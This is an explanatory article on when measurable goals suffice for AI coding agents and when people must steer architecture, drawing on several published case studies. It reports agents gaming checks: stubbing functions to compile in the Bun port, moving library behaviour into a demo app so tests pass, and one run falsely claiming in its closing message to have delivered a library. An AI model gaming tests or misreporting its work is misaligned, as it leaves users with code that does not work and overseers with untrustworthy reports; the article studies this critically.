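# When measurable goals are enough for AI coding agents, and when people still need to steer the architecture

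## What is the difference between giving an agent a goal and steering its design?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and reacting to the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. People direct such agents in broadly two ways. One is to set a measurable goal, which is a result that a program can check without human judgement, such as passing a test suite or reaching a certain speed. The other is architectural steering, in which people decide how the software fits together and give those decisions to the agent before, during or after its work.

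Suppose the staff of a small online shop open a sales report every morning and wait four seconds for it to load. One person asks an agent to "make this report load in under 200 milliseconds with identical output", and another asks it to "add customer accounts to this product". Both requests fit on one line, but the agent could probably finish the first without asking any questions, while the second depends on many decisions that the request leaves out.

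### How a coding agent works

On its own, a language model only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and feeds back the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a request to use a tool (to list the files in a folder, for example) or a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model sends the user a message and requests no more tools.

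For the slow report, the cycle might go like this. The agent reads the report's code and finds that it queries the database once for every line. It plans to fetch all the lines in one query, edits the code, and runs a script that times the report and compares it with the old one. The script prints 310 milliseconds and two differences, because some lines now come out in another order. The agent adds a sorting step and a database index (a lookup structure that finds rows faster), then runs the script again. This time it prints 170 milliseconds and no differences, so the agent stops. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying, with the phases blending into one another.

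An agent's basic loop doesn't check whether the work is right. The turn ends when the model produces a closing message, which it may do too early. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for Claude Code users, recommends supplying a check because otherwise "looks done" is the only signal available, and mistakes remain until a person notices them. The check can be a test suite, a script that compares outputs, or a screenshot to compare with a design.

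Users can also have a separate model decide whether the agent may stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command that sets a goal for the session. Each time the agent tries to stop, an evaluator model checks the goal and sends the agent back to work unless it has met the goal or reached its turn limit. The guide's example is to get a homepage's score on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, to 90 or above and to give up after five tries. Numeric goals suit this arrangement because the agent can't decide that a lower score is "good enough".

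The check therefore determines both when the agent stops and what it works towards. Anything the check omits can still affect the result through the user's instructions or the model's habits from training, but if the agent gets it wrong, no failing test will prompt a correction.

### What makes a goal measurable

Something has to decide whether the agent's work meets the goal, and software testers call it an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. Formally, it is a function that takes a record of what testers did to a system and what they observed, and returns true or false. The observations can include execution time and power consumption as well as the program's output. Both halves of the slow-report request have a ready-made oracle, because the old version supplies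 the right answer for any input and a clock measures the speed.

Even this oracle has gaps, and Barr and colleagues provide terms for describing them. Let G be an ideal judge who is always right. An oracle D is sound if everything it accepts is right, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is right, G(a) ⇒ D(a). If the report prints the time of day at the top, a strict comparison rejects correct versions, so the oracle is incomplete and somebody has to exempt that line.

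D may also be partial, giving no verdict on some cases. For example, if the script replays saved requests against a frozen copy of the data, an agent could store each finished report and keep serving the stored copy. The script would pass this because no saved case changes the data between two requests. The person who asked for "identical output" meant tomorrow's output as well, but would have thought that too obvious to write down.

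When no automatic check is good enough to judge whether software behaves correctly, the last resort is a person who knows the informal expectations. Much of the request for customer accounts has to be checked this way.

### What the request for accounts leaves open

Part of the job is easy to write tests for, such as checking that a new customer can sign up and that only the right password works. An agent could pass these tests in many ways. Here are some of the decisions it would have to make, each with two answers that pass the tests.

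| Decision that nobody stated | Two answers that work today | A later event that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| What an account stands for | One person, or a company with several people | A customer wants five colleagues on one subscription |
| What identifies a customer | The email address, or a permanent number | A customer changes jobs and loses the old address |
| What happens to earlier guest orders | They stay separate, or they join the account with the same email | A customer asks for a refund on an old order |
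| What deletion means | Erase everything, or erase personal details and keep the invoices | An auditor asks for invoices from two years ago |
| Which staff may see which data | Everyone sees everything, or support staff see orders only | The company hires an outside support firm |
| How other code gets at account data | Any part reads the database table, or every part goes through one accounts module | The company moves its accounts to another supplier's system |
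| Where the login rules live | Spread over the pages that need them, or in one place | A large customer insists on its own login system |

A specification is a written statement of what the software must do, in prose, examples, interfaces or tests. It could settle most of these rows, but it is hard to write. Some rows are open questions that nobody at the company has considered. Others are tacit requirements, which the software's owners know or would recognise but have not written down. For example, the company's accountant knows that the invoices have to survive.

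*Unknown knowns* (2011), an abstract for a conference panel on requirements, lists reasons why such knowledge goes unsaid. People may withhold it for some advantage, fail to see that it matters, be unable to put it into words, or not realise that they have it. Leaving things unsaid is also normal and saves a lot of effort. *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* (Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, 2013) adds that both sides must share the same understanding of whatever they leave out. A colleague of ten years shares much of that understanding, while an agent has general knowledge of software and whatever it can find in the files and the request.

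For larger features, Anthropic recommends having the agent interview the user first and write up the answers as a specification. This should work well for the invoices, since the accountant would answer immediately if asked. It seems less promising for knowledge that people can't put into words.

The last two rows differ from the rest because a customer using the product could not tell the answers apart. They concern architecture, which is how a system is split into parts, what each part is responsible for, and which parts may depend on which. A team that wants a particular answer can impose a design constraint, which is a rule about how developers or agents must build the code rather than what the code must do. For example, a team might require that only the accounts module read the accounts table. Some design constraints are fairly easy to turn into measurable goals. A short script can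 check this one by searching the code for forbidden reads and failing if it finds any, but someone still has to think of the rule and decide that it is worth having.

### Why architecture resists measurement

SEBoK's *Architecture (glossary)* reproduces the international standard's definition of architecture, which includes the principles of a system's "design and evolution". Evolution is hard to test because a test runs against the program as it stands today, and the right-hand column of the table lists events that haven't happened. On the day the agent finishes, scattered database reads and a single accounts module work equally well. The difference appears a year later, when the same change takes an afternoon with the single module and a month with the scattered reads. A team could try out a few likely changes in advance, but guessing well which ones to try takes much of the knowledge that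 the test was meant to replace.

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that programmers hold that knowledge in their heads as a "theory", which is the main product of programming, and that the code and documents are by-products. People who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real activity it supports, and justify why the part is as it is. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and so where a change belongs.

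Naur's main case is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B was motivated and competent, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A spotted the problem instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

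Those patches may have passed every test. Naur observes that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that are "all correct" in terms of the program's behaviour, but that only some of them fit its design. A program can keep running and producing useful results after its team has dissolved. Its "death", as Naur calls it, becomes visible when somebody requests a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

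Naur went further and claimed that nobody could write the theory down, so rebuilding it from documents alone is strictly impossible. His evidence is thin. He gives a couple of cases from his own experience or from acquaintances, which show that documents fell short in those cases but not that they always must. He also argued that seeing where a change belongs requires recognising similarities between situations, and that no list of criteria captures those similarities. That may be true of lists, but in 1985 Naur had no reason to consider whether it holds for a language model, which picks up similarities without anyone listing criteria for them.

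The agent does have a practical disadvantage. Anthropic explains that each Claude Code session starts without the conversation from earlier ones, and only saved notes and project instructions carry over. The agent keeps its understanding of the design only as far as it was recorded in those notes or in the code. At the start of each session, it is roughly in group B's position, with nobody from group A to consult unless the user steps in.

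Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, builds on Naur but puts more faith in writing. Storey describes a student team whose progress stalled in week eight of a course. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey calls a team's unrecorded goals, constraints and reasons "intent debt", and recommends recording them early, in specifications, tests and notes on decisions. One main disagreement between people who would trust an agent with a good document and people who would not is how much of a design can be captured in text.

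When changes disregard the design, the damage accumulates. *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) distinguishes two ways this happens. Architectural erosion comes from violating the architecture, which the paper compares to removing load-bearing walls. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. It makes the system's form less clear, which makes later violations easier.

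Suppose an agent has to print customers' names on invoices, and the quickest way is to read the accounts table directly instead of going through the accounts module. The names appear and the tests pass, but after ten such shortcuts, moving the accounts to another supplier's system means changing eleven places instead of one. Breaking the design's rules in this way is called erosion. If the agent always goes through the module but the code ends up with four different ways to look up the current customer, the design is drifting.

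Later writers describe the result as a gap between the intended architecture and the one developers built. Li, Liang and colleagues (2021) use that definition in their research survey, *Understanding software architecture erosion*, and add that erosion can have an "incubation period" during which the software performs well. They use "intended architecture" to mean the one the team wants now, which may differ from the one in the original documents. Researchers have developed tools to detect erosion, but a tool can only measure the gap if somebody has kept the description of the intended architecture up to date.

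### The range from goal to steering

Several arrangements fall between a bare goal and close steering, and they differ in how many rows of the table people settle rather than leave to the agent. With tests alone, the company checks that signing up and logging in work, and the agent decides everything else. A prose specification can add that accounts belong to companies and that invoices survive deletion, which settles behaviour but little of the structure. Interface contracts settle some of the structure by fixing the exact functions, with their inputs and outputs, through which other code may use account data, but they leave the inside of the accounts module to the agent.

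A design document explains how the parts of a system divide the work, and why. An agent or a new employee can apply those reasons to cases that the writers didn't foresee. Teams may keep a short version in a context file, a text file of project instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session. More detail is not always better. Perry and Wolf wanted architects to state only the necessary constraints, without prescribing particular solutions that satisfy them. On a smaller scale, a user can ask the agent for a plan and correct it before the agent changes any code. Anthropic advises skipping this step when one sentence would describe the whole change.

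In the most hands-on form of steering, a person reviews every pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase, before it is merged. The reviewer can reject a change for a reason that nobody had put into words before, so unwritten requirements can still affect the code. However, reviewing every change takes up the reviewer's time.

Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, describes much the same range in terms of where people stand relative to the loop. People "outside the loop" state the outcome they want and let agents work out how to build it. People "in the loop" inspect the code as agents write it, and become a bottleneck because agents write faster than anyone can read. Morris prefers people to be "on the loop". When they dislike a result, they change the specifications, checks and guidance that led to it, and let the agent produce a better one.

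How much of this effort is worthwhile depends partly on how long the software must last. In the blog post *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, a developer whose projects run for decades dismisses code quality altogether for one-off programs, since regenerating them is usually easier than maintaining them. For software that people will keep changing, the same developer considers architecture more important with agents than before, because clear boundaries let an agent work on one part without loading the rest. Morris likewise values tidy code for its effects, including the time and money agents spend on the next change. The online shop could reasonably rely on tests for its sign-up form and still have someone read every line that deletes an invoice.

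## What have agents built from a measurable goal alone?

Agents have written a C compiler, moved large programs from one language to another and helped to rebuild old games, with tests or an older program used to check the results. People still made decisions in all of these projects, though it isn't obvious at first how many. Anthropic employees ran the first three projects below using an agent the company sells, so Anthropic is reporting on its own product. It also chose which projects to publicise, and outsiders can't tell how many similar attempts failed. They can check some of the results, since the source code of the compiler and of Bun is public.

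### A C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking 16 agents in early 2026 to write a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel. They had to write it from scratch, without internet access. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had produced 100,000 lines of Rust. Their compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

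The harness gave each agent its own copy of the code and ran it in a loop, starting a new session with the same prompt whenever one ended. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small file naming it in a shared folder. If another agent tried to claim the same task, the version-control system forced it to choose a different one. No agent was in charge, and most picked whatever problem looked most obvious next.

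Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the feedback from them, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the check is wrong. Carlini collected good test suites, wrote scripts that built real open-source programs with the new compiler, and turned the agents' mistakes into new tests. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features while adding new ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block those changes.

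With hundreds of separate failing tests, the agents could easily divide the work. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. To get around this, Carlini used GCC, an established open-source compiler, as an oracle. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the mixed kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If it didn't, the script could recompile some of that share with GCC and try again.

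If each retry halved the number of suspect files, ten retries would narrow about 1,000 files to one. Because the files were chosen at random, different agents got different bugs to fix. The script only had to check whether the kernel worked, without comparing the two compilers' machine code, which would differ anyway. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files both went through the new compiler, and the agents needed another search technique to find those pairs.

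The agents didn't finish everything. An x86 computer starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code their compiler generated for that stage was over 60 kilobytes. Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The compiler also generates less efficient code than GCC does with all its optimisations switched off. Efficiency is easy to measure, and Carlini had assigned an agent to it, so the inefficiency looks like a limit of the model (Claude Opus 4.6, since overtaken by newer models) more than of the oracle.

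Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, a classic design close to that of LLVM, the framework Clang is built on. He compared the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. Carlini had asked for a few design features, such as support for several kinds of processor, without explaining how to provide them. The agents could fill in the rest from their training, since engineers settled how to organise a C compiler decades ago.

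Lattner was more critical of the details, citing an optimiser that rereads assembly text instead of working on a structured representation of the program, and a parser that recovers badly from errors. The compiler also appears not to read the system's header files, which describe what the operating system offers to programs. Instead, the agents built the parts that their tests needed into the compiler. Lattner considered this the most serious flaw and a sign that the compiler wouldn't cope well with programs outside its tests. Lattner thought the compiler's public bug reports confirmed this.

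Lattner attributes the flaws to the agents optimising for passing tests where a person would have built general abstractions. This fits the flaws, although one expert's reading can't establish why an agent wrote something. The tests were what Barr and colleagues would call a partial oracle. Most compiler tests probably use correct programs, for example, so they reveal little about how a compiler responds to a typing mistake.

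### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. Anthropic, whose Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that were causing crashes and leaks. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Agents using a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5 took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May, and cost about $165,000. The change added just over a million lines.

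Bun already had an excellent test suite for checking the rewrite. Its developers had written the suite in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig version and the Rust one. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the Rust version only after the whole suite had passed on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted, and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

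Before the agents translated anything, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude saved the answers as a porting guide. Agents then wrote a second document on how long each piece of data must stay in memory. They tried these rules on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once, in loops where one agent wrote code and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the change without the author's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled cleanly but freed memory while another library was still using it.

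Some agents took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get every component to compile, they replaced the troublesome functions with stubs. They also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the practice stopped within a few hours. Sumner generally corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the code, much as Morris recommends with "on the loop".

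After the merge, 19 regressions (things that used to work but no longer did) came to light, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, a check that something is true. The agents used a Rust equivalent that is left out of release builds. One of these assertions contained a step that live reloading needed, so live reloading worked in the developers' debug builds but not in the released ones. In another case, an agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects hit the new limit, but the test suite had never come near it.

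Some figures in press coverage differ. In *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*, Vanek reports that 99.8% of tests pass and that the project reached this level in six days. Those figures describe an earlier stage of the work, and both Sumner and Anthropic put the pass rate at the merge at 100%. Vanek also reports 13,000 "unsafe" blocks, Rust's term for code whose use of memory the compiler can't fully check. That roughly matches Sumner's count of about 13,000 uses of the keyword, covering about 4% of the code. Most of the blocks are a single line that deals with a C or C++ library.

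Some evidence also comes from outside the company. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched the released Claude Code program in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files, so the new Bun was already running on users' machines. Prisma's hosting service pauses idle programs, and the old Bun's database connections stopped working after a pause. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who tested the Rust version against the same failures and said it handled them "perfectly". Sumner's team released the first stable Rust version on 20 August (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

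### A port with no test suite to inherit

Many programs lack tests that could carry over to another language. Anthropic's guide to large code migrations describes one such program, an internal tool that Mike Krieger, co-lead of Anthropic Labs, moved from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Hundreds of agents worked through eight phase gates, which are checks they had to pass before moving on. A final check compared every command's output with the Python original's.

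Krieger had Claude build the missing oracle, a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and listed the differences. He treated any change in behaviour as a bug. Claude then designed a larger set of tests, and for four nights in a row it ran them and fixed what broke. Anthropic says the port took a weekend, which can hardly include all of this work.

Sumner had kept Bun's structure, but Krieger wanted a new structure for the TypeScript version. The Python version provided the right output for each command, but no guide to organising the new code. Krieger's rulebook was therefore a design document, and reviewing agents tried to find flaws in it. Krieger then ran the entire migration three times, revising the rules after each of the first two runs and keeping only the code from the third. Krieger was still steering the architecture, but by trial and error on complete programs,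 which few teams could have done when people wrote the code.

### How much steering a measurable goal can hide

Ladybird is a web browser that an independent team is building. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes using Claude Code and Codex to port part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part turns JavaScript into bytecode, the compact instructions that the engine runs. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks. Kling, the project's founder, would have expected it to take several months by hand.

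Kling required the Rust version's output to match the C++ version's byte for byte. It did, and there were no regressions across 52,898 tests from test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and their output compared on every script. Ladybird (2026) has since made the Rust version the default and kept the C++ one available for comparison.

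Kling calls the port "human-directed, not autonomous", although the test results alone make it look like a job that agents could have done unattended. Kling reports choosing what to port, in what order, and what the Rust should look like, through "hundreds of small prompts". Requiring identical output doesn't settle what the code should look like, and Ladybird's developers will have to maintain whatever the agents wrote. Kling didn't try the port without the prompts, so nobody knows how many were necessary. Sumner's port was far larger and used a newer model, and it seems to have been done without such detailed prompting. Still, Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting their loops. Willison called the result "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which suggests that the tests alone weren't enough.

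Some of this human effort went to chores rather than architecture. Sumner also had to stop agents from running commands that disrupted one another's work, and to keep the machine from running out of disk space. Better harnesses could presumably take over such chores. Choosing the new program's structure is a different kind of contribution, which the accounts tend to mention only in passing.

A hobby project shows more clearly what happens without enough structure. The programmer vjeux wanted to move Pokémon Showdown, a simulator of Pokémon battles, from JavaScript to Rust, and began by asking Claude to port it line by line. Claude produced thousands of lines, and the only check at that stage was whether they compiled. They did, but Claude had "simplified" anything complicated and had defined a Pokémon move in two incompatible ways in two files.

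On the second attempt, vjeux had a script copy each original JavaScript method into the Rust code as a comment, next to where its translation would go, and put every method in its own file. The oracle compared whole battles, checking that both versions reached the same state at every turn when given the same random seed and moves. Over three weeks, Claude fixed hundreds of differences, about one every 20 minutes, without any help on individual bugs. Of the first 2.4 million battles, 80 diverged. But vjeux still spent many days tidying the code between long runs, because Claude kept scattering special cases for particular moves around it even after being told not to. The oracle couldn't catch this, since misplaced code can produce the right result.

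In *Constrain the Agent, Not the User*, Nadeau (2026), a researcher at Autodesk, argues from a similar project against the usual advice that users should go slowly, divide up the work and write clear specifications. Nadeau had agents write an emulator, a program that imitates the three chips of an old games console with exact timing. A written specification would have run to hundreds of pages, and one misplaced "and" or "or" could have crashed a game. Nadeau instead gave the agent access to an older implementation and let it compare results after each piece of work. The agent then completed the sound and graphics chips with little supervision.

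Nadeau also argues that constraints work better when the harness enforces them than when they are only written in the prompt. When Nadeau asked the agent to explain code for an obscure 1970s processor, the agent made things up. It did much better with a debugger and instructions to test each theory, but it skipped some tests, and errors remained in those places.

This argument is persuasive for emulators, but the title understates what the user has to do. Nadeau reports that whenever the agent got stuck, it made progress again only after Nadeau found the right way to ground it. The user's work shifts from writing instructions to building oracles, which is worthwhile when one oracle can answer thousands of questions. In another project, colleagues had the missing information and there was no older program to consult, so Nadeau built an agent that interviewed them.

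### From rebuilt games to proofs

*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (404 Media, October 2026) reports that hobbyists now use AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, a task that used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that the work suits agents because a computer can check the result against the original. In the strictest check, a script compiles the reconstructed code and compares every byte with the game the studio sold.

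Compiling a game usually strips out the programmers' comments, most of their names for things and the division into files, so an agent could match every byte with code that nobody can follow. That code would pass the oracle's check just as a clear version would.

Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case of a measurable goal. Somebody states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A proof about a sorting function can cover every possible list, while tests try only a finite number of cases. An agent can make any number of attempts with almost no risk that the checker will accept a wrong proof. The main risk is that the theorem doesn't fully state what the code should do. If it requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

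### What the strong oracles have in common

Most of these projects had a trusted reference, an older program that could show the correct result for cases nobody had thought to test. Willison argues that Ladybird's combination of a conformance suite and a trusted implementation makes this kind of work "much more of a safe bet". Agents can also copy a reference's mistakes. Sumner's agents copied a filename-handling error from Bun's Zig code, and it surfaced only because the port had a lower limit that made the error reachable. When people have to build their own check for correct behavior, Anthropic advises running it on the original program, which should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, which should fail.

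The tests also have to be thorough. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system that used agents to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code in languages such as JavaScript. A person stepped in between one and eleven times per program, for about five minutes each time. All six translations passed every test that the agents had, but they passed between 62% and 92% of separate tests that the agents never saw. The agents' tests did run 74% to 88% of the lines in the C programs, but running a line once doesn't test everything it might do.

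Agents may need to check their work thousands of times, so each check has to take little time and compute. Carlini noticed that agents would spend hours running tests, and added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests. Speed also affected when agents checked their code in the two Anthropic ports. Krieger's agents checked each piece of TypeScript as they went, because the check took seconds. The Rust check takes minutes, so Sumner banned it while the agents were translating and had them work through the errors afterwards.

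A test result is much more useful if it points to the cause of a failure. Ladybird's port had to match the original at two stages, first in the parser's description of the JavaScript and then in the bytecode. If the descriptions matched but the bytecode didn't, the fault had to be in the second stage. A single overall score doesn't help locate the fault, as Wang and Sengupta (2026) found in a project at the bank JP Morgan Chase. In *From Translation to Superset*, they had a language model translate the command-line version of Codex from Rust to Python, and judged the result by running both versions on benchmarks for agents.

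On Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks, the Python port first scored 0% and eventually reached 42.5%, against 47.5% for the original. The benchmark exposed faults that unit tests (checks on small pieces of code) had missed. For example, OpenAI's service rejected the port's description of one of its tools, so the port always fell back on a different interface. A low score showed that something was wrong, but the developers had to work out what. Similar scores also don't show that two programs behave alike. The port has 41,000 lines of code and the original has 648,000. The paper attributes the difference to Python's expressiveness, but a score on 80 tasks can't show how much of it is due to missing behaviour.

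The last common feature is that in nearly every case the architecture already existed, either in the program that the agents were translating or, for the C compiler, in decades of earlier compilers. Bun shows how much this helped. Sumner made one major change to the old structure, deciding to split a single block of code into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Sumner says this caused the trickiest errors of the port, because the compiler rejects circular dependencies between packages and the old code had many parts that depended on each other. The agents had to work out where that code belonged and move it, which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. They fixed those quickly, since each error named a file and a line.

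## Does passing the tests mean the request was met?

Most of the projects above were translations, where people mainly wanted the new program to behave like the old one. When a request also covers the form the software should take, an agent can pass every test and still not deliver what was requested. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes a clear case.

### A finished demo and an unused library

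The three Microsoft researchers asked agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made interface parts. The table lets people sort and select rows, resize columns and move around with the arrow keys. The original uses the web framework React, and the agents had to rebuild it in another, Angular. The new version also had to be a library of components that other developers could put into their own apps. The task file asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and explicitly ruled out one big demo.

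The agents could read the original table's code, and 222 browser tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. A library needs an app to run in, so the tests ran against a demo app that the agent built. Agents with access to the tests could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. The original table passed all 222, so a faithful copy would have passed them too.

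The researchers used GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 as its model. Each model tried the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total.

| Condition | Claude's scores | GPT's scores | Runs in which the demo did some of the library's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | None (the researchers supplied the demos) |
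| Access, with a warning that the tests were an aid and not the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, with looser instructions and no such warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real libraries that each got between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours wrong. Claude spent 17 to 27 minutes on each library and checked its work with its own unit tests, which didn't cover clicking and dragging. In one run it considered trying the table in a browser, then decided that "the unit tests cover the logic".

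When Claude could run the 222 tests, it worked for one to four hours and ran them at least 35 times. Eleven of the 12 runs with access to the tests scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT run, never used the tests and scored 161.

Judging by the scores, agents with access to the tests almost completed the job. But in 7 of those 12 runs, the demo contained behaviour that belonged in the library. Sometimes the library had no working code for a feature such as sorting, and the demo did all of it. In other cases the library had sorting code, but the demo used its own copy. One GPT run put everything into a single 1,758-line file with no library, but its closing message still listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among the things it had delivered.

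Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries and rerunning the tests. Column resizing, for example, has 29 tests. In one Claude run with a perfect score, they replaced the library function that sets a column's width with one that does nothing, and 12 of the 29 tests failed, so that demo must have been using the library. They did the same to a GPT run that also had a perfect score, and all 29 tests still passed because the demo had its own resizing code. Across all the runs, they found 12 such unused pieces of library code, and disabling them didn't change any test results.

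So the score gave no information about those 12 pieces. Some might have worked well if an app had called them, but the researchers scored each of these runs only on the agent's own demo. A developer who installed the library would be relying on code that the 222 tests never ran. Lattner found something similar in the C compiler, where the agents had built in the parts of the system headers that their tests needed.

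The researchers could have measured whether each library worked. The agents without tests hadn't shipped demos, so the researchers wrote a small app around each of those six libraries and ran the 222 tests through it. If every agent had faced a check like that, none would have gained by moving the behaviour into a demo. But each library had a different interface, and connecting one to the tests took up to 382 lines of adapter code. A standard test app would only work if someone specified the interface in advance, which is a small piece of architectural steering.

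The wording of the task file may have mattered too. Keyboard navigation stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 runs with access that had a demo. The task file asked for it as a directive, which is Angular code that attaches to page elements, but asked for sorting and selection as services, which an app has to call. Ma and colleagues suggest this difference as a possible explanation but didn't test it.

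Access to the tests didn't always do harm. All three Claude runs with the warning scored 222 and routed everything through the library, a better result than any run without the tests. But none of Claude's six runs with access included unit tests of its own or the file that describes an Angular library for publication, while all three runs without access included both.

The study tested two agents on a single task, with only three runs per condition. The two sets of instructions also differed in several ways, so the warning may not explain why Claude did better with it. Both companies have released newer models since. Ma and colleagues present their result as proof that this can happen, and leave open how often it does.

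### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied more ordinary work using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source Python projects. The agent gets an issue and the project's code from when the issue was raised, and an automated grader runs tests taken from the project. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would agree with the grader's results.

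Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests from agents, most of which had passed the grader. They reviewed them much as they normally would, but weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which suggests that reviewers are inconsistent or that standards have changed. METR therefore treated 68% as the realistic maximum and divided the agents' merge rates by it, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

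Suppose an agent passes the tests on 56 of 100 issues, and maintainers would merge 21 of those fixes. The raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 21 by 0.68 gives about 31, which reduces the gap to 25 points. These invented numbers are close to METR's average gaps of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

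The adjustment is rough because it is based on only 47 fixes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted figure in the example would be between 26 and 38, leaving a gap of at least 18 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already part of their projects. If that made them more generous to those fixes, the adjusted gap is too large.

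Maintainers rejected fixes for three main reasons. Some had poor code quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke something else in the project. The rest didn't properly solve the issue, which the tests were meant to check, so the gap isn't only a matter of taste. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had far fewer fixes that failed the grader than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more whose only fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

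METR also measured the gap in terms of task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes when the grader judged the work, but that length dropped to about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged it. Both estimates are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but METR is confident that the grader's figure is much higher.

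METR qualifies this result because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might have fixed many of the quality problems, and the newest model in the study came out in late 2025. The human fixes averaged about 17 lines, so the issues offered few chances to get an architecture wrong. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' work look slightly better than it was.

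Newer evidence comes from *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark published in October by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects and wrote down what a change must do before they would merge it. In the first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), some criteria are blockers. A reviewer would refuse a change for failing any one of them, and a change that fails one scores zero for the whole task.

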